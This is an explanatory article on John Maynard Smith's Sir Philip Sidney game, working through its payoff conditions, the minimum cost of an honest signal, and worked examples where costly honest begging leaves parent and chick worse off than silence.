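# The Sir Philip Sidney game and when costly signalling leaves everyone worse off

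## Honest requests between parties whose interests partly conflict

The Sir Philip Sidney game is a simple mathematical model of a request for help. One party knows how badly it needs something. Another party has it, cannot observe the need, and must decide whether to give it away. The British biologist John Maynard Smith published the game in 1991 to find out when such a request can be honest, and biologists have since used it mostly to study young animals begging from their parents. The same problem also arises between job applicants and employers, between poor households and aid programmes, and perhaps between AI developers and the regulators who ask them to show that their systems are safe.

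The standard example is a parent bird returning with food to a begging chick. If the chick is hungry, the parent benefits from feeding it, because the meal may save the chick's life. If the chick has already eaten well, the parent does better to eat the food itself. The chick gains from a meal either way, and the parent cannot directly tell how hungry it is. So if begging is enough to bring food, a well-fed chick should beg too, and once every chick begs, the parent has no reason to respond. Yet in many species hungrier chicks seem to beg harder and parents seem to give them more, which raises the question of why a parent should believe the begging.

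In *Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle* (Web of Stories), part of a 1997 interview with Richard Dawkins, Maynard Smith contrasted animals with humans, who remember being lied to and discount the liar's next statement. Lachmann, in *Costly Signalling*, adds that lies can also bring punishment, as they do for a witness in court. He also notes that no guarantee of honesty is necessary where both sides want the same thing. A parent that gives an alarm call to its young, for example, has nothing to gain by deceiving them. The chick's case is harder because its interests and its parent's only partly overlap.

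### Terms

The *signaller* (the chick) knows its own state and may send a signal, and the *donor* (the parent) holds the resource and decides whether to give it. The signaller's *type* is the state that the donor cannot see, such as hungry or well fed. A *signal* is an act that works by changing what the donor does, such as a cry that brings food. A *strategy* is a complete rule for acting, so a chick's strategy has to cover both states. "Cry when hungry, keep quiet when fed" is one strategy, and "always cry" is another.

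Biologists usually use kinship to explain why a parent gives up food for its chick. *Relatedness*, written k, is the weight, from 0 to 1, that each party gives to the other's survival; between a parent and its chick it is ordinarily one half. A party's *inclusive fitness* is its own survival chance plus k times the other's. In an invented example, giving up a meal lowers the parent's survival chance by 0.1 and raises a hungry chick's by 0.4. The parent's inclusive fitness changes by −0.1 + ½ × 0.4 = +0.1, so it gains by feeding the chick. If the chick is well fed and the meal raises its chance by only 0.1, the parent's inclusive fitness changes by −0.1 + ½ × 0.1 = −0.05, so the parent does better to keep the food. But the well-fed chick's inclusive fitness changes by 0.1 − ½ × 0.1 = +0.05, so it still gains from the meal. Their interests partly conflict because both gain when the parent feeds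 a hungry chick, but only the chick gains when the parent feeds a well-fed one.

A chick doesn't have to work this out. Saying that it "wants" the food is shorthand for saying that chicks that behave this way leave more copies of their genes. The value of k doesn't have to come from shared genes either. Bergstrom and Lachmann (1997), in *Signalling among relatives. I. Is costly signalling too costly?*, note that any common stake will do, such as the stake each member of a mated pair has in the other's survival. They also warn that treating k as a fixed number is a convenience. A full genetic model would include relatedness and test stability more thoroughly.

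An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, one for each party, where neither party would gain by changing only its own. For example, it is an equilibrium if chicks never cry and parents ignore crying. A chick that started to cry would waste energy because its parent would not respond, and a parent that started to listen would gain nothing because no chick cries.

An *evolutionarily stable strategy* is one that rare mutants cannot displace once nearly everyone uses it. In Web of Stories' *Developing the Evolutionary Stable Strategy theory*, Maynard Smith explained that classical game theory asks what a reasonable player would do against another reasonable player. Since an animal may be "as thick as two planks", he asked only whether a mutant would fare worse against the population than its members fare against one another. If chicks that cry only when hungry leave more descendants than the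 occasional mutant that cries all the time, honest crying passes this test. The test is slightly stricter than the one for an equilibrium, which allows alternatives that do equally well. If listening has no drawbacks, a parent that starts to listen in the silent nest just described does as well as one that doesn't, so listening could spread there by chance.

How much the donor learns depends on the equilibrium. In a *separating equilibrium* every type sends a different signal, so the donor learns the type. For example, hungry chicks cry to their parent and fed chicks keep quiet. In *silent pooling* nobody signals, so the parent feeds every chick if chicks are needy enough on average and otherwise feeds none. In *partial pooling* groups of types share a signal, so the donor learns the group but not the type. In Lachmann's example, chicks send one signal up to a certain level of hunger and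 another above it. Partial pooling needs at least three levels of hunger, because with only two the chicks either all send the same signal or reveal their exact level.

### The handicap principle

The Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that signals stay honest because they are costly. A strong peacock can carry an enormous tail and still escape predators, but a weak one with the same tail would lose more to predators than it gained in matings. Peahens can therefore trust the tail as a sign of strength. This "handicap principle" won wide acceptance after Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, proved for a broad class of signalling models that a stable system of signals exists when Zahavi's conditions hold, and that signals in any stable system must be honest, costly, and costlier for worse signallers. Biologists still argue over how many real signals the principle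 describes.

Maynard Smith had been among the doubters, but he disliked having an unwritten theory in circulation and had persuaded Zahavi to set it out for the *Journal of Theoretical Biology*. Zahavi sent him the typescript with a letter dated 2 December 1973, which is now at the British Library. Maynard Smith then tried to model the idea. Dawkins recalls, in a passage reprinted in Discover's *Math convinces Dawkins*, that Maynard Smith could not find a mathematical version that worked but left open the possibility that someone else might.

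In Web of Stories' *How Alan Grafen proves Zahavi's Handicap principle*, Maynard Smith was asked in 1997 what had gone wrong with his own early model. He answered that in his model the display burdened a weak male exactly as much as a strong one. In Grafen's model it burdens the strong male less, because his strength makes it easier to bear, and whether the handicap principle works depends on this difference. Maynard Smith complained that Zahavi would not use formal models and so had never been able to identify the assumption that needed changing. He accepted Grafen's result and thought the paper important, but said that much of the mathematics was "well above my head".

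### Sidney at Zutphen

The simpler model that he went on to build takes its name from an Elizabethan poet and courtier. Sir Philip Sidney was fighting for the Dutch against Spain in 1586 when a musket ball broke his thigh outside the town of Zutphen. He died of the wound that October, aged 31. The famous part of the story comes from his friend Fulke Greville. According to Greville, in *Sir Philip Sidney at Zutphen*, an extract from his life of Sidney, the wounded man was riding back past the army, thirsty from loss of blood, and called for a drink. As he lifted the bottle to his mouth he saw a dying soldier whose eyes had turned to it. Sidney handed the bottle over before drinking, with the words "Thy necessity is greater than mine". (Many later versions have "yet greater".)

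The story of Sidney at Zutphen may not be true, though the game does not depend on it. Sidney's friend Greville, the only source for it from the period, was not there, because Queen Elizabeth had forbidden him to leave England. He drafted his account between 1604 and 1614, roughly two or three decades after the event, and it was not printed until 1652. The historian Blair Worden gives another reason for caution in *Friend to Sir Philip Sidney* (1986). He explains that Greville followed classical rules, under which a biographer selected and heightened his hero's merits so that readers would imitate them. Worden does not hold this against Greville, whose age regarded idealised praise as a proper way to encourage virtue.

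### Why Maynard Smith built a toy

The game first appeared in a two-page note in *Animal Behaviour*, which the British Library lists among John Maynard Smith's papers as "Honest signalling: the Philip Sidney game". The same archive has a folder of his handwritten workings on what he was then calling the "Sir Philip Sidney" problem. The folder is in a file catalogued as *Honest Signalling*, along with computer printouts from August 1991 and letters that he and Grafen exchanged about honest signalling in 1993, so he evidently did not think the note had settled the matter.

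In Grafen's model, males vary continuously in quality and choose from a continuous range of displays, and finding the stable strategies means solving a differential equation. Maynard Smith wanted the same logic in a form that readers could check with school algebra. In Web of Stories' *My explanation of the Sir Philip Sidney game*, he describes a much simplified version of Grafen's model, which he at first expected to add nothing except simplicity. Sidney can give the soldier the water bottle or keep it. The soldier is either dying, and will not survive without the water, or only thirsty, with a decent chance of surviving without it. The soldier can ask for the water or stay silent, and the question is whether he can be relied on to ask only when he is dying.

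The question has a trivial answer if the soldier is a stranger, because a Sidney shaped by natural selection would gain nothing by helping him and would keep the bottle whatever the soldier did. Maynard Smith therefore made the soldier Sidney's brother, drawing on the biologist W. D. Hamilton's work on how selection can favour help between kin. Bergstrom and Lachmann call the two players Philip and Robert, and the real Sidney did have a brother named Robert.

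The game also differs from the anecdote in that a request may carry a cost, whereas Greville's soldier only looks at the bottle, which costs him nothing. This cost is the same for a dying soldier as for a thirsty one. Maynard Smith's earlier model of the peacock's tail failed because it made the same assumption. Requests in the game can still be honest because the water is worth more to a dying man, who will accept a cost that a thirsty man may not. Grafen's condition concerns the ratio of a stronger signal's cost to its benefit, so a difference in benefit can keep signals honest just as a difference in cost can.

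In some circumstances the model supported Zahavi's view that a request must be costly to be honest. But it also showed that a free request is reliable in a whole range of circumstances, a result that Maynard Smith said "fell out of the model" and that he called obvious in hindsight, though he had not thought of it beforehand. If the water is worth asking for only when Sidney would gain by giving it, the thirsty brother has no motive to pretend. Cost matters between full agreement and indifference, where Sidney would help only one kind of brother but both kinds would like help.

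In the Sir Philip Sidney game, a donor with one bottle meets one signaller once, with no memory of past lies and no punishment for them. Both players know the donor's condition. These omissions make the model a poor description of any particular nest, but they keep it simple enough to write down all the sensible outcomes and compare them.

### Stable is not the same as good

Maynard Smith had asked whether honest signalling could be stable. When it is, the needy get help, the donor is not fooled, and neither party gains by changing its behaviour alone. Whether the arrangement is good for them depends on how it compares with the others they might have been in. Bergstrom and Lachmann point out that there might be another equilibrium at which no information passes and both players are better off.

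In a nest where parents feed only the chicks that cry hard, a hungry chick that kept quiet would go without food. A parent that ignored the crying would feed chicks that did not need it or withhold food from chicks that did. But every hungry chick burns energy on crying, and this may total more than the parent saves by telling hungry chicks from fed ones. If so, both parent and chicks would be better off in a silent nest, but neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone.

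Grafen's proof does not show that signalling leaves males better off either. In his model the better males end up fitter than the worse ones, even after the harm done by their displays, but this compares males within a population that advertises, not that population with one in which nobody advertises. Grafen also endorsed Zahavi's claim that selection on a wide class of signals necessarily produces waste. In one of his worked examples, each male has to advertise enough that a slightly worse male would not benefit from copying him, so the level of advertising required builds up from the worst male to the best. As the viability of the worst male is set closer to zero, the advertising of the best males rises without limit and their chance of surviving can become arbitrarily small, even though the signals remain honest and the strategies stable.

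## How the game works and when honest signalling is stable

The Sir Philip Sidney game has only two kinds of signaller, so calculating how costly a request must be before a donor can trust it takes only a few subtractions.

### Rules and payoffs

The donor starts with a resource that it cannot divide, such as a single meal. Whoever ends up with the resource is certain to survive. In Bergstrom and Lachmann's notation, the chance of surviving without it is 1 − a for a needy signaller, 1 − b for a healthy signaller, and 1 − d for the donor. Going without reduces a needy signaller's chance of survival more than a healthy one's, so a is larger than b.

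The signaller is needy with probability m and healthy with probability 1 − m. It knows its own state and either sends a signal at a cost of c or stays silent at no cost. The donor sees whether the signaller signals, but not its state, and then gives the resource away or keeps it. The table lists the resulting survival chances, with the signaller's first and the donor's second.

| Signaller's state and action | Donor gives | Donor keeps |
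|---|---|---|
| Needy, signals | 1 − c, 1 − d | 1 − a − c, 1 |
| Needy, silent | 1, 1 − d | 1 − a, 1 |
| Healthy, signals | 1 − c, 1 − d | 1 − b − c, 1 |
| Healthy, silent | 1, 1 − d | 1 − b, 1 |

The signaller incurs the cost c whether or not the donor responds. If a chick could stop crying once fed, and so avoid part of the cost, it could in effect blackmail its parent by harming itself until the parent fed it. Bergstrom and Lachmann exclude such cases.

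Each party's inclusive fitness is its own survival chance from the table plus k times the other party's. Suppose k = 0.5, a = 0.9, b = 0.5 and d = 0.3. (These numbers are invented for easy arithmetic, and no single meal matters so much to a real bird.) Feeding a needy chick changes the parent's inclusive fitness by −0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = +0.15. Feeding a healthy chick changes it by −0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.05, so the parent does better to keep the food. But a healthy chick gains 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35 from a free meal, so it has a motive to pretend to be needy.

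Maynard Smith used different letters in 1991. As *Maynard Smith revisited* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2025) restates his version, a Donor meets a Beneficiary who is thirsty with probability p. The Donor survives with probability 1 if he keeps the water and U if he gives it away. Without the water, a thirsty Beneficiary dies, while one who is not thirsty survives with probability V. Their relatedness is r. In Bergstrom and Lachmann's letters, p is m, r is k, U is 1 − d and V is 1 − b. In Maynard Smith's game a is 1, because a thirsty Beneficiary always dies without water. Bergstrom and Lachmann made it slightly more general by letting some needy signallers survive without help.

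### The possible strategies

The signaller has four strategies: never signal, signal only when needy, signal only when healthy, or always signal. The donor also has four: never give, give only after a signal, give only after silence, or always give.

Bergstrom and Lachmann discard one strategy for each party. They drop "signal only when healthy" because a signal only tells the two states apart, so in their view it doesn't matter which state it marks. They drop "give only after silence" because they think it is never the donor's best choice. This leaves three strategies for each party and nine possible pairs.

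Leaving the strategy "signal only when healthy" out of the analysis does little harm. If healthy chicks cried and parents fed the silent ones, a healthy chick would lose c by crying and then go without a meal. It would do this only if the meal left it worse off by more than c, which requires kd > b + c. A healthy chick that wants the food will keep quiet and get it, so this reversed code cannot be honest when a healthy chick has any incentive to lie.

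The case for dropping "give only after silence" is weaker. When nobody signals, a donor with this strategy gives every time, so it does as well as one that always gives. Where giving to everyone is the donor's best policy, the two strategies therefore tie for best. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi report that Simon Huttegger and Kevin Zollman, who studied how the game evolves, consider the omission a mistake. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, keep all four strategies on each side. Dropping the strategy does not affect whether honest signalling is stable once it exists, because a donor that gave only after silence would then feed the healthy chicks instead of the needy ones. It may affect which outcome a population reaches to begin with.

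Only one of the nine strategy pairs can be a separating equilibrium: the honest pair, in which the signaller signals only when needy and the donor gives only after a signal. Whenever this pair is an equilibrium, so is silent pooling, in which the signaller never signals and the donor either always gives or never gives. The honest pair is stable if neither party could gain by changing its strategy while the other keeps its own, which gives one condition for each party.

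### The donor's condition

Suppose that signallers are honest. A donor that receives a signal then knows that the signaller is needy. Giving lowers the donor's survival by d and raises the signaller's by a, and the donor counts k times the signaller's gain. It therefore gives if ka > d. A donor that meets silence knows that the signaller is healthy, and it keeps the resource if d > kb. Dividing both by k gives a single condition:

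a > d/k > b

The middle term, d/k, is the smallest gain to the signaller that makes up for the donor's sacrifice. In the running example it is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The needy chick would gain more than this (0.9) and the healthy chick less (0.5), so the parent wants to feed only the needy chick.

The condition can fail in two ways. A donor with too small a stake in the signaller will not help even in an emergency. If the signaller were a half-sibling, with k = 0.25, the donor would count its gain as only 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, less than the donor's loss of 0.3. A donor with a large enough stake will help whatever the signaller's state. With k = 0.7, even a healthy signaller's gain counts for 0.35, which is more than the loss. With these values of a, b and d, honest information is useful to the donor only if k lies between one third and 0.6.

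The signal's cost c does not appear in the donor's condition because the signaller has already incurred it when the donor decides, so the donor's choice cannot change it.

### The signaller's condition

Now suppose that the donor gives only after a signal. A needy signaller that asks for the resource gains a from it and pays c for the signal. It also loses kd, because the donor gives up d and the signaller has a stake of k in the donor's survival. Asking is worthwhile if a > c + kd. A healthy signaller that lies pays the same c and bears the same kd, but gains only b. It stays silent if c + kd > b. Together these give:

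a > c + kd > b

In words, a signal has to be worth its full price to a needy signaller and too expensive for a healthy one.

In the running example kd is 0.15, so the condition becomes 0.9 > c + 0.15 > 0.5, and honest signalling is stable for any c between 0.35 and 0.75. At c = 0.5, a needy chick has an inclusive fitness of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 if it cries and 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6 if it keeps quiet. A healthy chick has 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 if it keeps quiet and 0.85 if it lies by crying. At c = 0.8, even a needy chick does better to keep quiet, so chicks stop signalling.

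When both conditions hold as strict inequalities, any party that changes its strategy alone does strictly worse. A rare mutant therefore does worse than the rest of the population, so honest signalling is evolutionarily stable as well as an equilibrium. This is equally true at c = 0.7 and at c = 0.4. A population with the higher c is just as secure against mutants of this kind, even though its needy members needlessly give up a much larger chance of survival to get the same meal.

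### The minimum honest cost

Bergstrom and Lachmann therefore ask what the cheapest believable signal would be. Rearranging c + kd > b gives c > b − kd, so the *minimum honest cost* is

b − kd

The minimum signal cost equals what a healthy signaller would gain from a successful lie if the signal had no cost. It would gain b from the resource and lose kd through the harm to the donor. In the running example, the minimum is 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35. At this cost, a healthy chick does equally well by lying or keeping quiet, and at any higher cost it does worse by lying.

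The formula does not contain m, the proportion of signallers that are needy. A signaller that asks only when needy and one that always asks behave identically when needy, so that part of their average fitness cancels out when the two are compared. They differ only when healthy, which happens with probability 1 − m. This factor multiplies both sides of the comparison, so it cancels too. The формula therefore depends only on the choice facing a signaller that already knows it is healthy, and the number of needy signallers elsewhere does not affect that choice.

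The minimum a needy chick must give up to make its cry believable does not depend on the proportion of chicks that are needy. If 99 chicks in 100 are needy, each of the 99 must still give up at least 0.35, although only one chick might have lied. If one chick in 100 is needy, the minimum is the same. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi credit Maynard Smith with showing this in his original note, and Bergstrom and Lachmann find the same independence when need comes in many degrees.

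The exact figure depends on how the cost enters the game. Bergstrom and Lachmann subtract c from the signaller's survival chance, while Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi multiply the chance by 1 − c. Bergstrom and Lachmann report that, according to Maynard Smith, the two methods give similar results. The signaller's condition is the same under both, because a signaller that gets the resource has a survival chance of 1 − c either way. The donor's condition changes because multiplication scales down the signaller's survival chance both with and without the resource. The resource therefore adds only a(1 − c) to that chance, and the donor gives only if this exceeds d/k.

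This changes the result in the running example. At the minimum cost of 0.35, the parent's food would add 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585, slightly less than the 0.6 needed to repay the parent, so honest signalling would break down. Subtraction also has a defect, since a needy chick that cried but got no food would have a survival chance of 0.1 − 0.35 = −0.25. The payoffs are therefore safer to read as scores for general fitness than as literal chances of surviving the day. All the calculations here use subtraction.

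### When the signal is too cheap

Suppose a cry costs only 0.2. If parents feed the chicks that cry, a healthy chick that lies has an inclusive fitness of 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 1.15, compared with 1 for keeping quiet. Healthy chicks that cry will spread until every chick cries, and the cry then carries no information.

What the parent does next depends on m, because it now has to judge by the average chick. Food raises the average chick's survival by ma + (1 − m)b, so feeding every chick that cries is worthwhile if

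k(ma + (1 − m)b) > d

With the example's numbers, this holds when more than a quarter of chicks are needy. If half of them are, the parent counts the average gain as 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and loses 0.3, so it keeps feeding. Every chick then loses 0.2 by crying for food that the parent would have given without the cry.

If only a fifth of chicks are needy, the average gain counts for 0.29 and no longer covers the parent's loss of 0.3, so parents do better to ignore the crying. Kane and Zollman compare the resulting cycle to matching pennies, a game in which one player tries to match the other's choice and the other tries to avoid a match. When crying is honest, parents do better to respond. Healthy chicks then do better to lie, and when lying is widespread, parents do better to stop responding. Once they stop, chicks save energy by crying less, and as lying declines the cry becomes informative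 again. In a *hybrid equilibrium* between these extremes, some healthy chicks lie and parents respond to only some cries. So a signal cost below the minimum rules out complete honesty, but it does not always rule out all communication.

### When a free signal is honest

The minimum honest cost can also be negative. If kd > b, a healthy signaller would lose more through the harm to the donor than it would gain from the resource, so a request can be honest at c = 0. Maynard Smith had not foreseen this result, and he returned to the question in "Must reliable signals always be costly?" (*Animal Behaviour*, 1994).

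If b in the running example falls from 0.5 to 0.1, a healthy chick survives nine times in ten without the meal. Being fed would change its inclusive fitness by 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05, while a needy chick still gains 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75. The healthy chick therefore keeps quiet even though crying would not reduce its survival, and the parent can believe any chick that cries. The parent also agrees about who should get the food, because the healthy chick's gain of 0.1 is far below the 0.6 needed to make up for the parent's loss.

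Kane and Zollman define conflict of interest by the opposite inequality, b > kd, and the donor's condition also requires b < d/k. Lying is therefore a problem only when b is between kd and d/k, which in the example means between 0.15 and 0.6. Below this range the healthy chick does not want the food, and above it the parent is willing to feed every chick. The range narrows as the two parties' interests get closer. At k = 0.9 it runs only from 0.27 to about 0.33, and at k = 1 it vanishes. Within the range, full honesty requires a costly signal, and the required cost rises from almost nothing at the lower end as the healthy signaller's gain grows.

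### Whose stake, and whose cost

Maynard Smith pointed out to Bergstrom and Lachmann that k can stand for any shared stake, not only kinship. Kinship is simpler because the same k applies to both parties. Where the stakes differ, the donor's stake in the signaller replaces k in d/k, and the signaller's stake in the donor replaces k in kd. If the donor has a large stake in the signaller but the signaller has none in the donor, kd is zero and the minimum honest cost rises to b, the full value of the resource to a healthy signaller.

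The cost c can also differ between healthy and needy signallers. The lower limit, c > b − kd, is needed only to stop healthy signallers from lying, and it applies to needy signallers only because the game assumes the same cost for both. In the later theory set out in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001), honesty therefore depends on the cost to a liar, which need not equal the cost to honest signallers.

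## When honest signalling leaves both players worse off than silence

Needy signallers bear a cost every time they signal honestly, so whether honest signalling is worthwhile depends on what would happen without it. Bergstrom and Lachmann compared it with silent pooling in the two-state game. They assumed the lowest cost that keeps signalling honest, which is the most favourable case for signalling, because a higher cost would add no information.

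### What an uninformed donor does

A donor in a silent nest learns no more than one that hears every chick cry, so the same rule applies to both. It always gives if

k(ma + (1 − m)b) > d

and otherwise never gives.

In the running example (a = 0.9, b = 0.5, d = 0.3, k = 0.5), an uninformed parent feeds every chick if more than a quarter of chicks are needy, and feeds none if fewer are. Maynard Smith's original analysis missed the outcome in which nobody asks and the donor always gives. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi credit Bergstrom and Lachmann with showing that this outcome exists, and it is the hardest one for honest signalling to improve on.

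### What the signal is worth and what it costs

A signal is useful only if it changes what the donor does. A parent that would otherwise feed every chick can use honest crying to withhold food from the healthy ones, and a parent that would otherwise feed none can use it to feed the needy ones. The *value of information* to each party is what that party gains from this change, before subtracting the cost of the signal.

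If the parent would feed every chick without signals, honest signalling changes the outcome only when the chick is healthy, which happens with probability 1 − m. The parent then keeps the food and saves d, but it also counts k times the chick's loss of b, so its gain is d − kb. The chick loses b and recovers only kd through its stake in the parent. If the parent would feed no chicks without signals, signalling changes the outcome only when the chick is needy, which happens with probability m. The parent then gains ka − d and the chick gains a − kd.

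The cost is the same in both situations. Only needy chicks cry, so a chick loses mc on average. The donor loses k times as much, because it has a stake in the chick's survival.

| | Donor would otherwise always give | Donor would otherwise never give |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information to signaller | (1 − m)(kd − b) | m(a − kd) |
| Value of information to donor | (1 − m)(d − kb) | m(ka − d) |
| Cost to signaller | mc | mc |
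| Cost to donor | kmc | kmc |

Whenever honest signalling is stable, the donor's value of information is positive in both columns, so the donor gains if that value exceeds its share of the signal's cost. But if a healthy chick has any motive to lie, b is larger than kd, and the signaller's value of information is negative in the left-hand column, where the parent would have fed it anyway. Reducing the signal's cost cannot turn this loss into a gain, because the information itself harms the signaller.

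### Half the chicks are needy: both lose

Suppose half the chicks in the running example are needy. The minimum signal cost that keeps signalling honest is b − kd = 0.35. A parent that can't tell which chicks are needy feeds them all.

If nobody signals, every chick survives and the parent's survival chance is 0.7. A chick's inclusive fitness is 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 1.35, and the parent's is 0.7 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.20.

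If chicks signal honestly, a needy chick cries and gets the meal, so its payoff is 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 1.00. A healthy chick keeps quiet and goes without, and its payoff is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.00. The parent's payoff is 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 1.025 when its chick is needy and 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 when its chick is healthy, or 1.1375 on average.

So honest signalling reduces the signaller's inclusive fitness from 1.35 to 1.00 and the donor's from 1.20 to 1.1375. Even needy chicks do worse, because they get the same meal without having to cry for it when all chicks stay silent.

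At the minimum cost that keeps signalling honest, a healthy chick does equally well by lying or keeping quiet. A needy chick that cries gets exactly what a successful liar would get, so needy and healthy chicks end up with the same inclusive fitness. The average signaller therefore has an inclusive fitness of 1 − b + k, however many chicks are needy.

The information lets the parent save food on half its chicks, at a net gain of 0.05 each time, so the information is worth 0.025 to the parent. But the parent's share of the cost of crying is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.0875, three and a half times as much.

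Bergstrom and Lachmann reduce the result to a condition on b. Given that an uninformed donor would always give, both parties prefer silence at the minimum honest cost if

b > m(kd) + (1 − m)(d/k)

The right side of the condition falls between kd and d/k (0.15 and 0.6 in the example), the range of b in which lying is a problem. When half the chicks are needy, it is halfway between the two, at 0.375, and b = 0.5 is above it. As need becomes more common, it moves towards kd, so a weaker temptation to lie is enough for honest signalling to leave both parties worse off than silence.

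The result holds across a range of values. With the other values unchanged, both parties lose whenever more than a quarter of chicks are needy, which is the same condition under which an uninformed parent would feed them all. If half are needy, both lose for any k between about 0.43 and 0.6. A higher signal cost leaves both worse off. At c = 0.7, honest signalling is still stable, but the signaller's inclusive fitness is 0.825 and the donor's is 1.05.

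### A fifth of the chicks are needy: only the donor loses

If only a fifth of the chicks are needy, an uninformed parent feeds none of them. Without signalling, a needy chick has an inclusive fitness of 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 and a healthy one has 1.00, for an average of 0.92. Honest signalling raises the needy chick's fitness to 1.00 and leaves the healthy chick's unchanged, so the signaller's average rises to 1.00.

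The parent's inclusive fitness falls slightly, from 1.21 to 1.205. Feeding the needy chicks is worth 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03 to it, but its share of the cost is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.035. If a were above 0.95 instead of 0.9, the parent would gain too.

When an uninformed donor would never give, honest signalling cannot leave the signaller worse off at any cost at which signalling is stable. A chick for which the meal isn't worth the cost of begging can stay quiet and go unfed, as it would have without signalling. But staying quiet doesn't protect the chick if an uninformed parent would have fed it, because it then loses that meal.

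The share of needy chicks does not affect the parent's comparison here, because both the value and the cost arise only when a chick is needy. The parent prefers silence if c > a − d/k, which in the running example is 0.35 > 0.3. In that example, the parent therefore loses from honest signalling whether fewer or more than a quarter of chicks are needy, even though it always does better to respond to the crying.

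Bergstrom and Lachmann compare this disagreement to the "battle of the sexes", a game in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different ways of doing so. The parent would gain if it could commit to ignoring all cries, because chicks would then stop crying. But once a needy chick has cried, the fitness it lost by crying can't be recovered, and feeding the chick raises the parent's inclusive fitness by 0.15.

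### When both gain

Honest signalling benefits both parties when lying brings little gain and real need is severe. Suppose a = 0.95, b = 0.3, d = 0.3, k = 0.5 and m = 0.3. A healthy chick now survives 70% of the time without the meal, so it has less to gain by lying, and the minimum cost that keeps signals honest falls to 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15. An uninformed parent feeds nobody, because the average chick's gain is worth only 0.2475 to the parent, less than the 0.3 it would lose by giving up the meal.

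The information is worth 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to the signaller, which loses an average of 0.045 by signalling. It is worth 0.3 × 0.175 = 0.0525 to the donor, whose share of that loss is 0.0225. The table compares each party's inclusive fitness in the three examples.

| Example | Signaller, honest signalling | Signaller, silence | Donor, honest signalling | Donor, silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, half needy | 1.00 | 1.35 | 1.1375 | 1.20 |
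| Running example, a fifth needy | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.205 | 1.21 |
| Weaker temptation to lie, 30% needy | 1.20 | 1.005 | 1.2825 | 1.2525 |

The benefit in the last row disappears when need becomes common enough, even if nothing else changes. Once more than about 46% of chicks are needy, an uninformed parent feeds them all, and the signaller does better in silence. The parent still gains from honest crying until two thirds of chicks are needy, because it withholds food from enough healthy ones. Above two thirds, both do worse with honest crying than with silence.

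### Why the cost can exceed the value

The minimum honest cost depends on what a healthy signaller would gain from one successful lie, not on how many signallers are healthy. The proportion of healthy signallers does affect the value of information, because the signal is useful only as often as it changes the donor's decision.

In the earlier case, 99 chicks in 100 are needy and each of them has to give up 0.35 to be believed. Honest crying saves the parent from feeding the one healthy chick in 100, for a net gain of 0.05, so the information is worth an average of 0.0005 to the parent. The parent's share of what the needy chicks give up averages about 0.173. It would therefore lose far less by feeding the healthy chick unnecessarily than by having the other 99 prove their need.

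Bergstrom and Lachmann call it disturbing that a very rare type can impose a high cost on all the common ones. *Signalling among Relatives II. Beyond the Tower of Babel* (Lachmann and Bergstrom, 1998) traces the problem to the requirement that every type send a different signal. If the donor must be able to identify the rare type, the common types must send signals costly enough to distinguish themselves from it.

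The cost of an honest signal can also be independent of how common each type is in games with more than two types. Nöldeke and Samuelson (1999), in *How costly is the honest signaling of need?*, find in models of parents and offspring that this cost is proportional to the fitness the parent loses by meeting the offspring's need, by a factor that depends only on relatedness. In economics, Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, find the same pattern among agents who incur costs to show that they are of a higher type. Their formula for each agent's signalling cost includes the benefits and cost advantages of the types below it but not how many agents belong to each type.

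Frankel and Kartik consider what an agent would gain if it could reveal its type for free, and measure waste as the share of that gain that signalling uses up. In a textbook version of their model, the share is exactly one half. A similar calculation for the running example gives about 47%, because a needy chick gains 0.75 from being recognised as needy and loses 0.35 by crying. In the example with a weaker temptation to lie, the share is about 19%.

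We cannot tell from this share whether signalling is better than silence. In the running example, it is 47% whether half the chicks are needy or a fifth are, yet the signaller loses from signalling in one case and gains in the other. Frankel and Kartik state that they are not measuring waste against a pooling equilibrium. To make that comparison, we also need to know what the donor would do without a signal, which depends on how common need is.

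### Why neither party can leave

Bergstrom and Lachmann explain why two parties might keep signalling when both would be better off in silence. They treat the two equilibria as a coordination game, in which each party's best choice depends on what the other is doing. The table shows the running example with half the chicks needy, listing the signaller's inclusive fitness first and the donor's second.

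| | Parent feeds only after a cry | Parent always feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Chick cries only when needy | 1.00, 1.1375 | 1.175, 1.1125 |
| Chick never cries | 0.80, 1.15 | 1.35, 1.20 |

Both parties would like to move from the top left to the bottom right, but this requires both to change. If a chick stops crying while its parent still waits for a cry, the chick's average falls from 1.00 to 0.80, because the parent treats silence as a sign of health and keeps the food. The chick cannot show that it has given up signalling, since a healthy chick in the old system is quiet too.

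A parent that changes its strategy alone also loses. If it feeds every chick while needy chicks still cry, its inclusive fitness falls from 1.1375 to 1.1125. Crying still reduces the needy chicks' fitness, and the parent now gives healthy chicks food it would have done better to keep.

In the bottom-left entry, where chicks stop crying and the parent feeds nobody, the parent has 1.15, slightly more than under honest signalling. It does better when needy chicks go hungry than when it bears its share of the cost of their crying. But the parent can't escape honest signalling this way, because the chicks decide whether to cry, and a needy chick does better to cry if the parent responds to cries.

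A few parents or chicks changing their behaviour at the same time would not be enough either. Suppose some parents start feeding every chick while the rest still wait for a cry. A needy chick that doesn't know which kind of parent it has does better to keep quiet only if more than about 53% of parents have changed. If some chicks stop crying instead, silence becomes a weaker sign of health, but a parent does better to feed silent chicks only once more than a third of chicks have stopped. Until then, the chicks that have stopped do worse than those that still cry.

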